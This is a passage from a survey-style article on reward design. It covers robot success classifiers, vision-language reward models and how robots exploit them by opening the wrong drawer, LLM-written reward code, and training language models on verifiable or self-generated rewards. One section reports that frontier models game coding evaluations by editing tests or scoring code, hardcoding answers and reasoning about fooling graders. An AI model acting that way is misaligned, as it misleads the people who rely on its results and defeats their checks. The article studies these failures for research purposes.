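P(success | s) = P(s | success) × P(success) / P(s),

where P(s) is how often the user visited that state. Suppose nine of ten examples show an object on a high shelf and one shows it on a low shelf. If the user tried the high shelf nine times and the low shelf once, both always worked. If the user tried each shelf nine times, the low shelf worked only once in nine. The ten pictures are the same in both cases.

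The basic method assumes that the user visited states as often as they occur in the agent's data. Eysenbach and colleagues also analyse the worst case, in which the agent prepares for any possible P(s), the frequency with which the user visited each state. The best policy then tries to reach many of the examples, not only the easiest to reach, so it still works if some are mislabelled. The basic method behaved similarly when it kept collecting data. In a small navigation task with two groups of success states, an agent trained on fixed data went to the nearer group, while one that kept collecting data visited both. A user who wants one book in one slot would prefer an agent that goes to the nearer group.

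### Deriving a reward from a single outcome

*Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (Rudner, Pong and colleagues, 2021) starts from one desired state g and estimates which actions an agent would probably have taken, given that it ended up at g. The exact answer is usually too hard to compute, so the paper uses variational inference, which finds the closest approximation within a family of simpler probability distributions.

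A reward emerges from this calculation. The agent learns a model that predicts the next state, and its reward depends on log p(g | s, a), the log of the probability density that the model gives to g as the next state. Nobody has specified when the agent should arrive, so it also estimates at each step the probability q that g comes next. The full reward is

r = q log p(g | s, a) − KL(q ‖ prior),

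where the second term keeps q close to an initial guess of 0.01. Later rewards count for a factor of 1 − q instead of a fixed γ. When the agent got into a state from which it could not recover, this factor dropped, which in effect ended the episode.

In six simulated tasks, the method usually got closer to the goal than Hindsight Experience Replay, two other goal-reaching methods and ordinary reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning was slightly faster only in a simple 2D task.

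Rudner and colleagues also replaced the learned model with a crude one that always predicts that the next state will be near the current one, with a fixed spread. Results hardly changed. In a task with a tap, the agent ended at 13% of its starting distance with the learned model and 15% with the crude one. With the crude model, log p(g | s, a) is a constant minus a multiple of the distance to g, so the method was rewarding closeness. This suggests that the guidance comes from the designer's choice of a type of model in which probability falls smoothly with distance. The learned discount contributed more than the learned model, since the agent ended at 37% when the discount was fixed at 0.99.

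### One classifier per task in 2026

Recent work on industrial robots uses success classifiers in a simpler form. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained a robot arm to insert a peg, a computer memory module and two parts of a data-centre tray. Each task has its own classifier, which takes images from cameras on the robot's wrist as input. The reward is 1 when the classifier's score exceeds 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

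To collect the training images, an operator steers the robot through short attempts and holds down a button while the task is complete. This gives about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure per task. The operator includes near-misses, such as a part that is only halfway in, sits crookedly or touches the wrong slot. Johannsmeier and Narang then freeze the classifier. Unlike VICE, it does not learn from the policy's later behaviour, so the near-misses have to be in the data from the start.

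The robot also gets 20 demonstrations, and a person takes over during training when it goes wrong. The final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of 100 trials per task, although only the memory task had more than one training run. These results show that a frozen classifier can support very reliable policies when people help with exploration. Johannsmeier and Narang compared ways of controlling and guiding the robot, not different rewards, so we don't know whether a hand-written reward would have done better.

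### What the examples leave open

Examples can share features that are irrelevant to the task. Eysenbach and colleagues generated their pictures of the open drawer with the gripper touching the handle, and their pictures of the lifted object with the object inside the gripper. VICE would correct a classifier that accepted any touch of the handle, because the robot would soon touch the handle of a closed drawer and VICE would use those states as negatives. But it would not correct a classifier that required both an open drawer and a touch, since every example has both. The robot might then hold on to the handle indefinitely. Varying the arm's position in the examples would fix this, but the user has to notice that it never varies.

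A classifier also can't detect anything its inputs leave out. For a table-clearing task, Eysenbach and colleagues created examples of success by deleting the object from the scene, and they scored an attempt as successful if the object ended up out of sight. A robot that knocked a cup onto the floor would therefore count as successful. Adding more examples or negatives can't help if clearing the cup properly and knocking it off the table look the same in the camera image. Li and colleagues gave the classifier for their robotic hand only the object's position, which keeps accidental features of the hand from affecting the result but also hides anything the hand does wrong.

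The boundary a classifier learns between success and failure depends on the failures in its data as much as on the successes. The drawer must open by at least 54 mm, but pictures of it open by 60 mm and 200 mm don't show whether 40 mm is enough. If every negative shows a closed drawer, the classifier could put the boundary almost anywhere below 60 mm. It might also accept an open upper drawer if no negative shows one. VICE can add such cases after the robot has found them, Singh and colleagues' robot can ask about them, and PAKT's operator has to think of them beforehand.

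## Can a pretrained model judge success or write the reward?

Johannsmeier and Narang needed thousands of labelled images for each of their success classifiers, and a classifier trained for one task doesn't work for another. A pretrained model could spare the designer this work, because it has already learned from many tasks and a new one can be described to it in a sentence. It can supply the reward by scoring videos of the robot's attempts or by writing a reward function in code.

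### From a video and a sentence to a score

To build a visual reward model, developers take a vision-language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of images and text, and train it further on videos of robots to rate how well a video matches an instruction. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) rates each attempt once, at the end, from 1 (no change relevant to the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). Robometer predicts progress between 0 and 1 and a probability of success at every frame. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) first writes a few sentences about what has changed since the last step and what remains to be done, then gives a progress score from −100 to 100. All three teams started from versions of the open model Qwen3-VL.

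Collections of robot videos consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them learns little about when to give a low score. Each team therefore used the successful demonstrations to create examples of failure.

Lee and colleagues made artificial failures by keeping a video and changing its instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if it is to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, before the task was finished. Their training set has 45,072 scored attempts, including some real failures that people had scored. Without the artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

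*Robometer* labels progress in demonstrations by time, so the fourth of eight frames counts as 0.5. This doesn't work for failed attempts, in which progress can rise and fall, so the model is also trained to predict which of two videos carries out an instruction better. If it gives the better video a probability q, the loss is −log q. *Robometer* describes three kinds of pairs: a success and a failure at the same task, videos of two different tasks with the instruction for one of them, and a demonstration alongside a version that runs partly backwards. The data cover more than a million attempts by 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people.

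For SOLE-R1, Schroeder and colleagues inserted random actions into simulated demonstrations. They calculated the true progress from the gripper's distance to the object and the object's distance to its goal, with weights tuned for each task. This calculation is much like the hand-written dense reward for the drawer. Users of SOLE-R1 don't have to write such a reward, but its developers wrote several to produce the training labels. For real videos, they measured progress by the order of the frames and reversed some segments. This produced 1.2 million written explanations with progress scores from 41,000 videos.

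### How well these scores train robots

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts whose scores people had checked. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro. The general-purpose GPT and Gemini models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Accuracy varied a lot between robots, and RoboReward's error was 1.39 points on videos of one two-armed robot.

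They then used the scores to improve a physical robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Pull a drawer out |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person judging each attempt | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward comes fairly close to the human judge on the drawer task. *Robometer* reports success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative across several ways of training robots.

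Lee and colleagues started from a policy trained on demonstrations. Schroeder and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the robot started with random movements and its only reward was the model's score. They used 40 tasks, in four families of simulated environments and on a physical robot. When SOLE-R1 supplied the reward, the robot succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with seven for GPT-5 and five for Gemini. With Robometer and RoboReward, success was close to zero outside one of the simulators. A robot that moves at random gets into many situations that no demonstration includes, so the reward model has to score videos unlike those it was trained on.

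Some teams adapt the model to their own robot first. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) wanted a general-purpose vision-language model to pick out successful attempts from generated videos. They found it too inaccurate without further training, so they fine-tuned it on real attempts labelled as successes or failures. This requires some of the labelling that a pretrained model was supposed to avoid.

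### Reward functions written by language models

In *Eureka* (2023), a language model writes the reward as code. A person supplies a description of the task, the code of the simulated environment and a fitness function, which measures how well a trained agent does the task. The language model writes several reward functions, and an agent trains on each. The reward function whose agent scores highest on the fitness function goes back into the prompt for the language model to improve.

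This automates much of the trial and error in reward engineering, but the fitness function still has to define success. For the drawer, the fitness function could be the test for a 54 mm opening. The language model then searches for intermediate rewards that help an agent pass that test. A mistake in the fitness function also affects which rewards the search keeps.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) set up a task in which a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. When trained with a reward from Eureka's method, the humanoid threw the package. That counted as a success because the package arrived, and how it got there wasn't clear from the numbers that Eureka uses as feedback.

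Their own system adds a vision-language model that divides the instruction into subtasks, scores videos of each trained agent on every subtask and describes what went wrong. The system then revises the reward with the best average score. On 12 tabletop tasks, both systems beat the benchmark's human-written rewards. On four humanoid tasks, the two had similar success rates, but the newer system followed the instructions more closely, as judged by another vision-language model, GPT-4.1.

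People still write the instruction, build the simulator, decide which quantities the code can read and choose the learning algorithm. For the humanoid tasks, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues wrote the instructions because the benchmark had none. The search also takes a lot of computing, since five rounds of four candidates require training 20 agents for one tabletop task. The newer system relies on a visual judge instead of a fitness function to choose between rewards.

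### More successes and more wrong drawers

Luo and colleagues tested training a robot against such a judge. They started with a policy for opening the middle drawer that had learned only from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of simulated attempts and opened the upper drawer instead, a wrong-object failure, in another 14.1%.

They then trained copies of this policy with different rewards, for 5,040 attempts per run, and tested each copy on the same 512 simulated starts. The control reward came from the simulator, which measured how much of the required 54 mm the middle drawer had opened. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

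| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures increased in all five runs that used Robometer's success probability as the reward. The five control runs had the same task, starting policy and learning algorithm, so the reward caused the difference. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result.

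Robometer's published recipe penalizes the robot for every step, rewards it for predicted progress and ends the attempt when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the predicted probability exceeded 0.6 in 89% of failures involving the wrong object but only 73% of real successes.

The fault carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a cabinet to match the simulated one and ran the trained policies on it without further training, for 120 trials per condition. The original policy had wrong-object failures in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained with Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's measure. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards had a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure, but the difference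 between the two rewards was too small to distinguish from chance.

A developer who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that training with Robometer was working.

### How a high accuracy figure hid the fault

Developers usually also check whether a reward model separates successes from failures. They often measure this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Robometer got 0.850 on the original policy's attempts, which looks good.

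The failures were of two kinds, though. Of the 424 failures, 352 were attempts that achieved little, and against these Robometer got 0.914. The other 72 were wrong-object failures, and against these it got 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is the weighted average:

(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 ≈ 0.850.

Because the easy failures outnumber the hard ones by almost five to one, the average says little about the hard ones.

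Changing the instruction showed that Robometer's scores depended on the type of task but did not correctly reflect which drawer the robot was told to open. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the scores of all the drawer videos fell almost to zero. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, videos of the robot opening the middle drawer still scored higher (0.747) than videos of it opening the top one (0.602). Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on more examples of the right action applied to the wrong object.

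These findings complicate an earlier result by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.83 in three simulated tasks between a reward model's accuracy on stored attempts and the performance of robots trained with it. Accuracy can be a useful guide on average without revealing a particular failure. Their drawer test on the physical robot used the instruction "Pull the drawer out", so the model didn't have to tell one drawer from another.

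In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) compare a reward model's average error on its data with the regret of the resulting policy, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy. They prove that a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model can achieve that level and still produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

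Suppose, for example, that five of 10,000 recorded attempts show a robot covering the camera. The reward model gives those five a score of 1 when they deserve 0, and scores the rest correctly. Its average error is only 0.0005, but a robot that covers the camera every time gets a perfect score without doing the task. Training changes how often each behaviour occurs, so a wrongly rewarded behaviour that was rare in the data can become the robot's usual one.

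### Why training increased both outcomes

Robometer scored successes slightly above wrong-object failures on the original policy's attempts, with averages of 0.64 and 0.61. One might expect training to favour the successes and reduce the wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues explain why it doesn't with a standard model of cautious training, which maximises

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ original policy).

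The KL term measures how far the new policy has moved from the original, and a large β keeps the two close. The solution multiplies the original probability of every attempt by an exponential factor and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β).

The figures below are illustrative, with β = 0.5 and one score for each outcome.

| Outcome | Original share | Score | exp(score/0.5) | New share |
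|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 20% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 36% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 25% |
| Other failure | 65% | 0.10 | 1.22 | 39% |

The right drawer's share grows most, but the wrong drawer's also grows because most of the attempts it replaces score only 0.10. If the wrong drawer also scored 0.10, its share would fall to 11% and the right drawer's would rise to 43%.

When β is large, the rate at which an outcome grows depends on a simple difference:

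average reward for the outcome − average reward for all attempts.

In the example, the average score is 0.285, so an outcome that scores 0.60 becomes more common. In the real experiment, the wrong-object failures averaged 0.61, while all attempts averaged 0.32.

Luo and colleagues also reweighted the 512 original attempts with this formula, choosing β to match the rise in reward during training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 over all eight runs. The prediction is approximate because reweighting only changes how often existing behaviours occur, while training can also create new ones.

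Under stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In a restricted version of the experiment, training could choose only among 24 fixed random inputs to the policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer would notice such a drop in successes, but in the main experiment success rose along with the fault.

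### Testing a reward before training

The formula needs only the original policy's attempts, so it can serve as a test before training:

1. Run the original policy, for 120 to 512 attempts in these studies.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

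In the last step, the right comparison depends on which outcome the failure replaces. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the overall average. Luo and colleagues' second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The original policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, and the right comparison was between those two outcomes.

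Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. Before training began, Luo and colleagues fixed three predictions. They expected training to increase wrong-object stacks if a decoy of nearly the same red occupied the higher-scoring position, but not if the cubes swapped places or if training also included a blue decoy that was easier to tell apart. In the first case, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% of attempts to 69%, while a reward based on true success eliminated them. In the other two cases, they fell from 18% to zero, and success rose to 88% with the cubes swapped and 84% with the blue decoy added.

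The test was right in all nine of the studies where they applied it, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. It also requires little labeling. A person can label a few hundred videos but would struggle to label the 5,040 attempts in every training run. But someone first has to think of the wrong-object failure as a category. The test can't reveal kinds of cheating that nobody has listed or that the original policy never tries.

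### Repairing the reward

A wrong-object failure scores well because the video shows a drawer opening. Luo and colleagues therefore edit the video before Robometer scores it. After each simulated attempt, their program restores the saved state for each of the eight frames, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and draws the frames again. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the edited video shows its arm moving beside a drawer that hasn't moved.

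This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training with the edited videos raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. On the physical robot, the resulting policies made wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong-object stacks disappeared, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

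A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, but the original policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512.

Redrawing the frames needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit a scene. Policies trained this way can run on a real robot, but the method can't correct a reward while the robot is learning in a real kitchen. It also assumes the robot gains nothing by moving unnamed objects, which would be wrong if the robot had to clear something out of the way first.

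A task-specific success classifier trained on labelled attempts also avoided the fault. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 simulated attempts at the drawer task. Starting from another policy, training with this classifier raised success by 15.8 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.2, while training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's worked no better than using the classifier alone.

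### Rewards that agents exploit and rewards too weak to learn from

Schroeder and colleagues sorted the failures in their 40-task test by comparing the model's estimate of success with the true success. If the estimate is high but true success is low, the robot has exploited the reward, which is a specification error. If both are low, the model correctly rates the robot as failing but hasn't given it enough guidance to improve, which resembles the exploration failures that sparse rewards cause.

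GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mostly in the first way, and SOLE-R1 mostly in the second. Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and recorded the main error in each. The table covers three of the models, and each percentage is based on a small number of attempts.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event, such as a latch releasing | 34% | 14% | 17% |
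| Could not tell an object's state from the camera view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit for a scene that looked close to success | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

A cautious model gives a low score when it is unclear whether the gripper has grasped an object. This makes the reward harder to exploit, but the robot may also get no reward for a near miss that it needs to learn from. Some robots hovered near an object or tapped a handle repeatedly while the predicted progress stayed low.

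The training data affected which failure was more common. Robots exploited the reward more often when Schroeder and colleagues left out the attempts with random actions and used only expert videos, some partly reversed. When they removed the written explanations, the scores became flatter and noisier, and more robots failed for lack of guidance.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce false successes by rewriting the instruction. With a general-purpose model as the judge, a simulated robot that had to fit a nut onto a peg earned more and more predicted reward but never completed the task. The model often counted picking up the nut as success.

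Their method starts with a few demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. It cuts each one off at every possible point, which produces many clips of unfinished attempts. A second model then proposes new wordings of the instruction, and the method keeps a wording if it raises

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

The small weight makes avoiding false successes the priority. On a can-moving task, the share of unfinished clips mistaken for successes fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of finished clips recognised as successes also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. This can be a good trade, because if a robot is rewarded for about two thirds of its successes and none of its failures, succeeding is still its best policy, though it may learn more slowly.

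Robots trained with the rewritten instructions did better on most of the simulated tasks. A physical robot trained this way to put a lid on a pot succeeded as often as it did when trained with a manually defined success test. Some of the new wordings were strange, including one that described a blue stick as red, apparently because that matched how the model interpreted the image.

The zero applies only to clips from the three demonstrations used to choose the wording. Every unfinished clip came from an attempt that later succeeded, so the method would have no examples of a robot opening the wrong drawer unless someone added them.

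## What happens when language models learn from sparse or internal rewards?

Maths answers and computer code are easier for a program to check than whether a robot opened the right drawer, which takes a visual judge to assess the camera image. The program can compare the answer with a key or run the code. Developers use the results of such checks as rewards to train language models, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some researchers drop the answer key and reward the model for being consistent or confident.

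### A checker as the reward

In RLVR, the policy is the language model. The state is the question plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete answer. Training repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For maths, it compares the final answer with a key. For code, it runs a set of tests.
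3. The algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, give the formula from GRPO, a popular algorithm for the third step:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a right answer gets the same +1.73, including those in any faulty step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls these rewards sparse because only the final answer is scored for correctness. It also says that exploration comes mostly from randomness in token choice.

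The checker alone defines success, so a model that gets the right number through wrong reasoning passes. If the tests for a sorting function use only three lists, a program that just stores those lists in sorted order passes, and so does one that can sort any list.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Evaluators have found many such cases in leading models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, describes how models from several developers tried to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code, often successfully. METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make the tasks resistant to cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. It warns that a model may seem to have an ability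 when it has only exploited the task.

According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents write the expected answers directly into their code or exploit the tests, and explicitly reason about how to fool the grader. Some do so even after repeating an instruction not to. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that an agent that can run code has many more unintended ways to pass.

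These reports describe evaluations of finished models, so they don't prove that training on verifiable rewards caused the cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested the connection more directly by training the open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with exploitable tests. It then measured cheating on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating or by writing special cases for the tests. Character training, which teaches a model rules or values, did not prevent the cheating when it came before the training on coding tasks.

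More detailed rewards may not reduce reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared partial credit for each test passed with all-or-nothing credit in a coding task and found a negligible difference in the final amount of reward hacking.

Çağatan and Zhao found a similar result in gridworld experiments. Assigning credit more finely, prompting models to explore and giving a bonus for varied actions all failed to close the gap between the visible reward and the hidden measure of safety. Clearer instructions helped in one game, a boat race where models could collect reward by stepping back and forth between two cells. Telling a model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22 without further training. A related model that reasons at length before it acts scored 48 without being told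 the goal.

### Rewards that need no answer key

Answer keys are expensive, and they become harder to write as models approach or pass the level of human experts. Several groups have therefore tried rewards computed from the model's own outputs. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these rewards.

In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position t. Pₜ is the model's probability distribution over all possible tokens at that position, and U is the distribution that gives every token the same probability. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is.

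| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common among the model's N answers, otherwise 0 |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ Pₜ) |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(Pₜ) |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σ log pₜ |
| Probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T |

Majority voting rewards agreement between separate attempts, while the other four reward confidence within one attempt. If the model considers two tokens equally likely, the entropy at that position is 0.69. If it gives one of them a 99% probability, the entropy falls to 0.06 and the reward rises. Self-certainty likewise grows as the probabilities move away from an even spread.

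These are intrinsic rewards, but they are the opposite of a prediction-error bonus because they reward the model for answers it is already sure of. They are based on the assumption that confident or common answers are usually right.

### How the most common answer takes over

Suppose a model answers a question with 12 in 40% of its attempts, with 15 in 35%, and with other numbers in the rest. The majority vote rewards 12, whether or not it is correct. He and colleagues work out the effect with the same model of cautious training that Luo and colleagues used for the drawer robot. If p is the current share of the majority answer, the best policy for one round of training gives it the share

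p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the share of answers that are 12 rises from 40% to 64% in the first round, then to 83% and 93% in the next two, while the share that are 15 falls from 35% to 4%. The model has become more reliable if the correct answer is 12, but it has almost stopped giving the correct answer if that is 15.

In practice, each round of training moves only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share still approaches 100% if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update increases its share. They extend the analysis to the other internal rewards and call the general effect sharpening, because training concentrates the model's probability on outputs that were already likely.

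A small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, was trained on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward based on trajectory-level entropy. On 22 of the problems, the model's main answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and its confidence grew. The main answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. The outcome depended on whether the answer with the highest reward was usually correct.

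### Early gains and later collapse

On a large set of problems, sharpening helps at first because the model's most frequent answer is often correct. He and colleagues trained the same model on about 17,000 maths problems, once with the majority vote and once with the true answers. Early in training, the majority-vote version scored as well as the other, or slightly better, on three sets of competition problems.

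The majority-vote reward then kept rising while the model's test scores fell, because the model had learned to give the same wrong answers consistently. He and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of answers per question, the sampling temperature and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable combination, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

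The five rewards failed in different ways:

- **Majority vote and self-certainty** declined most slowly. The vote looks only at final answers, so the model can't raise its reward through the wording alone.
- **Probability** led to very short answers. Every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1, so ten tokens at 90% confidence each earn 0.35, while a hundred earn 0.00003.
- **Both entropy rewards** led to repetition. They average over tokens, and once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can predict the next repetition almost perfectly. If ten uncertain tokens average −0.5, adding 90 almost certain ones raises the average to about −0.05.

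The last two failures are simple forms of reward hacking, and a better formula might prevent them. He et al. suggest that averaging the log-probabilities would reduce the bias towards short answers, but one of the entropy rewards already does this and led to repetition. No change to the formula would let the model identify which of its confident answers are wrong.

The starting model also affects how soon training collapses. With the majority vote as the reward, the basic version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a version trained further on example answers lasted longer. A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on worked solutions did not collapse during the experiment. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with true answers, so He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to choose which model to train. In their comparison,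 this test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They define collapse as the point where the reward agrees with the true one less than 1% of the time. Measuring that requires an answer key, although they say the test doesn't need one.

### When small datasets avoid collapse

He and colleagues trained the model for 600 steps on training sets of different sizes, from 32 to 16,384 problems. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems using three random seeds and got the same result each time.

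The proposed explanation is that a model can settle on an answer to each of 32 problems without changing much else. After 600 training steps, the KL divergence from the original model was about half as large for the model trained on 32 problems as for the one trained on 512.

This makes internal rewards more suitable for test-time training, in which a model practises on the questions it has to answer, without an answer key. Training on the 40 problems from the AMC 2023 competition improved the model's scores on those problems and on a separate competition, AIME 2024, and the model did not collapse.

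Scores on both competitions also rose when He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems chosen because its most common answer to each was wrong. After 100 steps of training, the majority vote was still wrong on all 32. The model can't have learned the right answers from these problems, so it must have learned something more general. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the early gains from internal rewards to learning the correct output format, which would fit this result. If that is the main reason, the gains may be smaller for a model that already formats its answers well.

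### Letting the model check its work

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination that works takes a search, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model solved these puzzles and then judged its own solutions, with the judgment as the reward. The model learned much more from this reward than from trajectory-level entropy.

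The judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the model found wrong solutions that its own check accepted, but their accuracy later recovered while the true success rate kept rising. The base model learned with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt. A version trained to follow instructions learned with both and improved from above 60% to above 80%. These results are encouraging, but the task is a small puzzle with solutions that are unusually easy to check.

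A model can also judge individual steps without an answer key. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, place a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measure how probable a language model finds these signs. The score for a first mistake at step j is

log(probability of minus after step j) + Σ log(probability of plus after each earlier step).

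Suppose the model gives plus signs probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 after three steps. The probability that the first mistake is at step 3 is then 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.65, compared with 0.07 for no mistake. Gadetsky and colleagues score several solutions together and train a separate judge to find the most plausible mistakes. They had to correct the joint score because it could become very high when every solution had the same label.

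When this judge supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, reward hacking was less frequent and less severe than with a judge trained on human labels, but it still occurred. For one small maths model, training with this judge gave 4% higher accuracy than rewarding correct final answers.

He and colleagues expect more from checks outside the model, such as compilers and proof checkers, because these don't become less reliable as the model improves. That is a good argument for formal proof checkers, as long as the theorem matches what the user meant. It is weaker for software tests, since METR found models that changed the tests.

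### Exploration bonuses for language models

Training on true answers causes a milder version of the sharpening problem. Researchers measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Song and colleagues found that a model in training at first solved new questions faster than the original model, but eventually solved fewer of its training questions than the original did with the same number of attempts. Its answers also became less varied on questions it had never solved. Learning to concentrate on one answer to the solved questions seems to have carried over to the unsolved ones.

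Song and colleagues' remedy is to apply the count bonus 1/√n to final answers, where n is how often the model has given that answer to that question. Counting answers is practical because the original models gave fewer than 50 different ones per question on average, whereas there are too many possible texts to count. Each update applies only to the reasoning before the final answer, so that the model can't get the bonus just by writing an unusual number at the end.

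This bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not reliably improve its test scores. A wrong answer to a maths problem stays wrong, so the model gains nothing by trying it again, but the bonus still rewards each repeat. The second version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive the first three times an answer appears, zero the fourth time and negative after that. A third version ignores history and penalises an answer for matching others in the same batch.

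The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly in one attempt, at the best point in training and averaged over three runs. The models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base. MATH and DAPO are sets of training problems.

| Model and training set | Correctness only | Plain count bonus | Bonus minus a constant | Batch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 23.1 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 24.1 |
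| Llama, DAPO | 21.8 | 21.4 | 24.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen, MATH | 38.5 | 37.9 | 39.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 40.3 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 41.3 |

The gains are consistent but small. The batch penalty increased variety more. At the end of training, it raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts by 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points compared with the plain reward.

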